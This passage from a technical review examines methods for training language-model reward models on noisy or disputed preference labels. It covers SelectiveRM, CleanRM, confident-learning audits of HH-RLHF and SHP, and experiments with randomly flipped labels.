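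Some of the labels that RE-PO rejected were plainly wrong. One prompt asked for the topic of a text as a single number, and the preferred response gave the number, then invented and answered more questions. RE-PO gave that label a 4% chance of being correct. Removing such labels is harmless, but the same procedure can exaggerate a real difference of opinion. If 60% of people prefer the short answer and 40% the long one, naive training learns a margin of 0.41, which reproduces the split. Loss correction with ε set to 0.2 treats some of the minority's labels as errors and raises the margin to 0.69, as if two thirds preferred the short answer.

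Keeping every label does not fully solve this. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models, even when trained on every annotator's label, favoured one response about as strongly on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. They got better results from a model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response. Such models need individual labels, but HelpSteer2 originally contained only average scores. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges the creators of preference datasets to release the individual labels.

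Anonymous labels cannot show which kind of disagreement a dataset contains. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved this for forced choices between two options. An even split can mean that everyone is guessing, that half the people firmly prefer each option, or that nobody has a preference but they had to choose. The labels look the same in all three cases, but guessing should be handled by denoising, firm disagreement by using separate reward models, and a lack of preference by asking a different question.

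Asking annotators to judge the same comparison twice separates firm preferences from guesses. If everyone is guessing, annotators contradict their own earlier answers as often as they contradict each other's, whereas annotators with firm preferences contradict only each other. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between the rates of disagreement between annotators and with oneself exactly measures the persistent part of the disagreement. Detecting when annotators have no preference requires an option to abstain.

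These checks need many labels because the proofs treat every pair separately. The simulations used 512 anonymous labels per pair, plus up to 64 repeated judgements and 64 with the option to abstain. MultiPref has four labels per pair, so a real study would have to pool similar pairs. Repeated judgements also cannot be used to distinguish a firm preference from a consistent mistake. An annotator who has misread the instructions will give the same wrong answer twice, and detecting the error requires checking the answer against the instructions or the facts.

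## Many methods compared on large fixed datasets

Reward models for language models are trained under conditions close to those that noisy-label methods were designed for. They have tens of thousands of labels, the dataset is complete before training starts, and the pretrained language model's features already capture much of what a text means. If scarce comparisons and shifting data were the main reasons noisy-label methods transfer poorly to reward learning, these methods should do well here.

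In 2026, Pan and colleagues reported two broad tests. The first compared 15 borrowed methods with their own, SelectiveRM. The second, in October, compared 19 borrowed methods and SelectiveRM with a successor, CleanRM. Both tests used three public datasets: HelpSteer, with helpfulness scores from 0 to 4; UltraFeedback, with overall scores from 1 to 10 from GPT-4; and PKU-SafeRLHF, which grades the severity of harm from 0 to 3. The researchers turned each score into a 1 or a 0 according to whether it exceeded a cut-off, so each item is a single labelled response rather than a comparison. They treated these labels as correct, flipped some of them in the training and validation data, and left the test data unchanged.

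In the SelectiveRM test, 20% of the labels were flipped in each direction, regardless of the response. The CleanRM test used feature-dependent noise. A model trained on the correct labels predicted a probability for each response, which determined the chance that its label was flipped.

SelectiveRM's experiments trained only a small three-layer network and kept the language model fixed. An existing reward model converted each response into a fixed list of numbers, and the network learned to predict the label from them. Training ran for up to 600 passes through the data, stopping early after 30 passes without improvement. CleanRM's experiments used the same reward model, small network and limit on passes.

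### Every method helped, the classical ones only a little

The table shows R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the predictions explain. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average label for every response scores 0.

| Training | HelpSteer, uniform flips | UltraFeedback, uniform | PKU-SafeRLHF, uniform | HelpSteer, feature-dependent | UltraFeedback, feature-dependent | PKU-SafeRLHF, feature-dependent |
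|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| Strongest borrowed method | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | – | – | – | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

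Among the borrowed methods, ILDE, which replaces each label with an estimated distribution over labels, performed best under uniform flips. TrainRef, which uses a small set of labels known to be correct, performed best under feature-dependent noise.

All the borrowed methods beat naive training on all three datasets in both tests. But forward correction and co-teaching, the two oldest methods in the table, added only 0.01 to 0.03, except on HelpSteer under feature-dependent noise. Neither scarce data nor distribution shift can explain these small gains. Feature-dependent noise cannot explain them in the first test either, because the flips were uniform, as forward correction assumes.

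The new methods scored best in the tests their inventors designed, but neither paper's results table gives the spread over repeated runs. SelectiveRM's lead of 0.005 over ILDE on UltraFeedback could easily be chance. SelectiveRM's score held up in the second test, where it beat every borrowed method that used no clean labels, although several of the same researchers ran that test.

### Matching labels to similar responses

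SelectiveRM is based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. It treats the labels in a batch as the supply and the model's predictions as the demand.

1. The model predicts a label for every response in the batch.
2. The program calculates the cost of matching label i with prediction j. The cost is the squared distance between the features of responses i and j, plus the cross-entropy loss of prediction j against label i.
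3. A solver finds the cheapest way of matching a share κ of the labels with predictions and leaves the rest unmatched. This is partial optimal transport. Ordinary optimal transport would have to match everything.
4. The model trains on the matches. Unmatched labels have no influence in that step.

Suppose a good response has a flipped label of 0, and the model gives both it and its near neighbours a probability of 0.9. Matching the label with any of these predictions gives a loss of at least 2.3, compared with about 0.1 for correct labels in the same region. The model predicts low values for some other responses, but their features are far away, so matching the label with them also gives a high loss. If κ is 0.8, the solver can drop the fifth of the labels with the highest loss, which is likely to include the flipped one.

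SelectiveRM's transport plan can match a label to the predictions for similar responses, so those predictions help decide whether the label is plausible. If each label could match only its own response's prediction, SelectiveRM would drop the labels with the highest loss, which is adaptive denoising training with a fixed share to drop. Like other selection methods, SelectiveRM needs an error rate, since κ works best near 1 minus that rate. Pan and colleagues estimated the rate with Cleanlab, a program that looks for label errors. They acknowledge that the method assumes correct labels are more consistent with similar responses than wrong labels are, which fails if the errors follow a pattern of their own.

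The paper proves an upper bound on the model's error on the responses that the solver keeps. The proof requires a loss that is bounded, treats label and prediction symmetrically, and satisfies the triangle inequality. The experiments use cross-entropy, which is neither bounded nor symmetric, so the proof does not cover the method as tested.

One result of their ablation is hard to reconcile with the formula. A version that left out the feature distances but still dropped a share of the labels scored 0.279 on HelpSteer and 0.751 on PKU-SafeRLHF, close to the full method. Without those distances, the formula doesn't connect a label with its own response. It uses only the share of 1s in each batch, which gives almost no information about which responses are good. The program presumably kept some connection that the written description omits.

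### How much of the gain is a change of scale

With 20% of the labels flipped, naive training maps a correct probability p to 0.2 + 0.6p and likewise narrows the margins between compared responses. This lowers R² but does not change which response scores higher.

The published scores can be used to check whether this happened. If naive training squeezed its predictions in exactly this way, and they were otherwise well calibrated, the reported squared error and R² determine how good the predictions would be without the squeeze. Under the same assumptions, those two scores also imply a mean absolute error, which can be compared with the one the paper reports.

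| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error of naive training, implied | 0.261 | 0.314 | 0.270 |
| Absolute error of naive training, reported | 0.258 | 0.315 | 0.273 |
| R² of naive training, reported | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| R² of naive training with the squeeze undone, estimated | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| R² of SelectiveRM, reported | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

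The implied and reported absolute errors differ by at most 0.003, so the naive model had apparently learned about as much as the data allowed, but its predictions were on a compressed scale. Subtracting 0.2 from its predictions and dividing the result by 0.6 would have made it as accurate as SelectiveRM on PKU-SafeRLHF and more accurate on the other two datasets. This correction requires knowing the true error rate, which SelectiveRM had to estimate.

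Early stopping probably prevented naive training from memorising wrong labels, although Pan and colleagues attribute its low scores to memorised errors. A model that had memorised wrong labels would make many confident predictions, so its absolute error would be much lower for the same squared error.

Forward correction should undo the squeeze during training. On PKU-SafeRLHF it cut the absolute error from 0.273 to 0.113, but the squared error only from 0.089 to 0.083. This combination is a sign of overconfidence, which an overestimated label error rate would produce.

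HelpSteer is also imbalanced, since its squared error and R² together imply that only about 10% of the test labels belong to the smaller class. If 20% of labels flip in each direction, 8% of all labels are in that class correctly and 18% are there by mistake, so about 69% of the labels in the smaller class are wrong. Randomly ordered comparisons cannot have this problem, because the better response comes first about half the time. The large gains on HelpSteer are therefore the least relevant to comparisons.

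None of the reported measures (R², squared error and absolute error) shows how often a model gives the higher score to the better of two responses, which is the usual test of a reward model.

### An error rate for every response

Feature-dependent noise compresses the learned rewards by a different amount for each response, which can reverse their order, so rescaling cannot correct it. CleanRM tries to learn this amount for each response, using a small subset whose labels are known to be correct (5% of the training data in the main test). The first of its two training stages estimates the noise rates.

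1. A network reads each response and outputs two rates: μ, the chance that a true 1 became a 0, and ν, the chance that a true 0 became a 1.
2. The program replaces each noisy label r with (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). If both rates are 0.2, a label of 1 becomes 1.33 and a label of 0 becomes −0.33. For a response whose true label is 1, the average over flips is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33, or 1.
3. Optimal transport measures how far the restored labels are from the clean ones. The cost again combines the difference between labels with the distance between features, after rescaling both within each batch. The network adjusts its rates to reduce the total cost.

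In the second stage, the reward model trains with backward correction, using each response's own two rates. Pan and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over the flips equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. The proof assumes that the rates are exactly right and that μ + ν is below 1 for every response. It does not cover rates estimated with error, or how much the loss varies. When both rates are 0.45, the correction divides by 0.1, so one such label can have a very large influence.

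A second theorem addresses whether the first stage finds the right rates. It assumes that the formula in step 2 can use the average label a response would receive given its true preference. In training, each response has only one label, and the formula turns a 1 into a value of at least 1 and a 0 into a value of at most 0. Raising the rates moves these values further from every clean label, so before the rescaling, the loss is always lowest when the rates are zero, meaning that no label was flipped. The theorem does not show how the method avoids this solution, so the evidence for the estimated rates comes from the experiments.

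The ablation separates the two stages. The scores are R² under feature-dependent noise.

| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One global rate, backward correction | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| A rate for each response, forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| A rate for each response, backward correction (CleanRM) | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

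Replacing the separate rates with one global rate cut the score on HelpSteer from 0.343 to 0.100. The global version still achieved about half of CleanRM's improvement over naive training on HelpSteer, 40% of it on UltraFeedback and a quarter on PKU-SafeRLHF. Knowing how errors vary between responses seems to matter more than having clean labels, because Gold Loss Correction, another borrowed method, uses clean labels to estimate a single set of rates and scored much like the global version (0.076 on HelpSteer, 0.422 on UltraFeedback and 0.702 on PKU-SafeRLHF). If the global rate made no use of the clean labels, their loss could still partly explain the drop.

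The simulation suited CleanRM well. It took the flip rates from a model's predicted probabilities, so they were probably a smooth function of the same kind of features that the rate estimator uses. Real annotators may err for reasons that the features barely capture, such as fatigue or a misread instruction.

The clean subset is small only in relative terms. At the dataset sizes that Pan and colleagues list, 5% is roughly 1,400 labels for HelpSteer and 5,900 for PKU-SafeRLHF, both more than the 1,000 comparisons used in total for the simulated walker. Fewer may be enough, since R² on PKU-SafeRLHF stayed above 0.80 when they cut the subset to 1% of the data. They did not train a model on the clean labels alone, so their results don't show how much the noisy labels added. Under the effective-sample-size rule, the noisy 95% has about seven times as much information as the clean 5% at a 20% error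 rate.

### Hundreds of passes on frozen features

Ordinary reward-model training makes far fewer passes and changes the language model itself. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, for example, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained their 2-billion-parameter models for two passes and an 8-billion-parameter model for one. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in a single pass when its training pairs were shuffled.

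The two settings differ in how models memorise labels. A small network on frozen features cannot change how it represents a response, but it can fit individual labels over hundreds of passes. Methods such as co-teaching gradually raise the share of labels they drop over those passes. A single pass leaves little time for such a schedule, and a correct label that the method drops is never used. However, the model has not yet trained on a label when its loss is computed, so a low loss cannot come from having memorised that label. It is an open question which of these effects matters more, and a ranking of methods from one setting may not hold in the other.

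Both papers also used their reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train language models with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. Another language model then judged whether the trained models' responses to harmful requests were safe.

SelectiveRM raised the safety scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 1.2% to 4.6% over naive training in five of six cases, and by 24% in the sixth, from 0.217 to 0.268. Two borrowed methods raised scores by less than 1% in some cases. CleanRM's gains were generally much larger, ranging from 19% to 79%. The largest was on one benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.287 to 0.515.

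The type of noise may explain part of this difference. GRPO usually divides rewards by their spread within each group, which cancels any uniform shrinking of the rewards, so uniform flips may have left little to correct. Feature-dependent noise can put responses in the wrong order, and GRPO cannot undo that. But the two tests used different language models and judges. The judges also counted any refusal as safe, so a model that refused every request would have earned a perfect score.

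### An audit that flags half the labels

Pan and colleagues also used Cleanlab to audit five preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 6.1% of UltraFeedback, but 39% of HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpful–harmless data) and 48% of SHP. If those flags were all correct, the human labels in the last two datasets would be little better than chance.

Cleanlab uses confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021. For two classes it works like this:

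1. A classifier predicts the probability of each class for every item, using a version of the model that has not trained on that item.
2. Each class gets a threshold, the average probability that the classifier gives to that class among the items labelled with it.
3. An item counts as a likely error if its probability for the other class reaches that class's threshold.
4. The counts give an estimate of the error rate, and the program flags about that share of items, starting with the least plausible labels.

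The thresholds adjust for a classifier that is generally underconfident or overconfident, but not for one that predicts the labels poorly. If a classifier's probabilities vary slightly around 0.5 and are unrelated to the labels, both thresholds are about 0.5, and half of the items in each class reach the threshold for the other. The audit's estimated error rate is then 50% even if every label is correct. SHP's 48% is close to what such a classifier would produce.

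The way the audit counted items probably made this worse. It lists 321,600 items for HH-RLHF, which has about 170,000 comparisons, so it seems to have treated each response as a separate item, labelled as chosen or rejected. But the label depends on the other response in the pair, so a mediocre response can be correctly labelled as chosen when paired with a bad one and as rejected when paired with a good one. Suppose the two responses in each pair have independent, uniformly distributed qualities, and a classifier measures quality perfectly but is given only one response at a time. Confident learning would then estimate an error rate of about 17%, even though every label is correct.

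Prediction is even harder with subjective data. On pairs where tastes split 60 to 40, even an ideal classifier's predictions will differ from 40% of the labels, and minority tastes cannot be told apart from mistakes in the audit.

A low estimated error rate doesn't prove that the labels are accurate either. GPT-4 wrote UltraFeedback's scores, and if it consistently overrates long answers, a classifier can learn the same bias. The audit then won't flag the wrong labels.

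### Leaving the flips untreated

A large reward model may tolerate random flips without any special method. Duan and colleagues flipped 25% of the comparisons in a mixed public dataset and trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on the result. The table shows the percentage of pairs the models ordered correctly in held-out data from the same dataset and in RewardBench, a separate benchmark.

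| Model and training comparisons | Same dataset, no added flips | Same dataset, 25% flipped | RewardBench, no added flips | RewardBench, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 68.8 | 66.0 | 64.5 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 75.7 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 72.1 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 77.5 | 76.4 |

The flips lowered RewardBench scores by 3 to 8 points with 40,000 comparisons and by about 1 point with 400,000. On the original dataset, they lowered scores by 2 to 3 points at either size. The 8-point loss came mostly from one category, reasoning, where scores also varied widely between other training methods.

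These results fit the formulas for effective sample size fairly well. In all four comparisons, 400,000 labels with a quarter flipped were at least as good as 40,000 without added flips. At a 25% error rate, the formulas give 400,000 labels an effective size of 100,000 on close pairs and about 43,000 on pairs where 90% of clean labels agree.

Label smoothing, which did not help the simulated robots, raised RewardBench accuracy by 5 points for one model and 7 for the other when they were trained on 40,000 comparisons with some labels flipped. With 400,000 comparisons, it lowered accuracy by half a point for one model and raised it by 2 points for the other. This suggests that regularisation is most useful when a flexible model is trained on a relatively small, noisy dataset. But for the older Gemma model, smoothing slightly reduced accuracy on the original dataset at both sizes.

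In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for five passes on fewer than 9,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2. Annotators had graded each comparison on a seven-level scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The model learned the boundaries between levels as well as the rewards. The researchers replaced some training labels with levels drawn at random.

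| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With 25% of labels replaced, accuracy matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by 4 points on RewardBench, although the paper's main text describes performance as matching the baseline. Replacing a label with a random level also adds less noise than flipping it, because a random level reverses the preference only three times in seven. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses about 21% of them, and on average weakens the labels as much as flipping 25% would.

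In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by a single level. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they moved every label. A shift of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it, so this result is little evidence of how well the method tolerates reversed labels. Scores still varied by nearly 4 points, with no clear relation to the amount of noise. They tested only their own loss, so some of the tolerance may come from the learned boundaries.

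Even so, a pretrained language model lost less than 9 points of accuracy on a few thousand comparisons with noise equivalent to flipping 25% of the labels. In a robot button-pressing task, the success rate of naive training with 10,000 comparisons fell from 93% to 22% when the error rate rose from 10% to 20%. Accuracy and success rate are not directly comparable, since a small loss of accuracy in a reward model can ruin a policy. But the number of comparisons was similar, so sample size alone cannot explain the difference. The language model began with useful features and learned from a fixed dataset, while the robot's reward model had to learn its features from noisy comparisons as the robot's behaviour changed.
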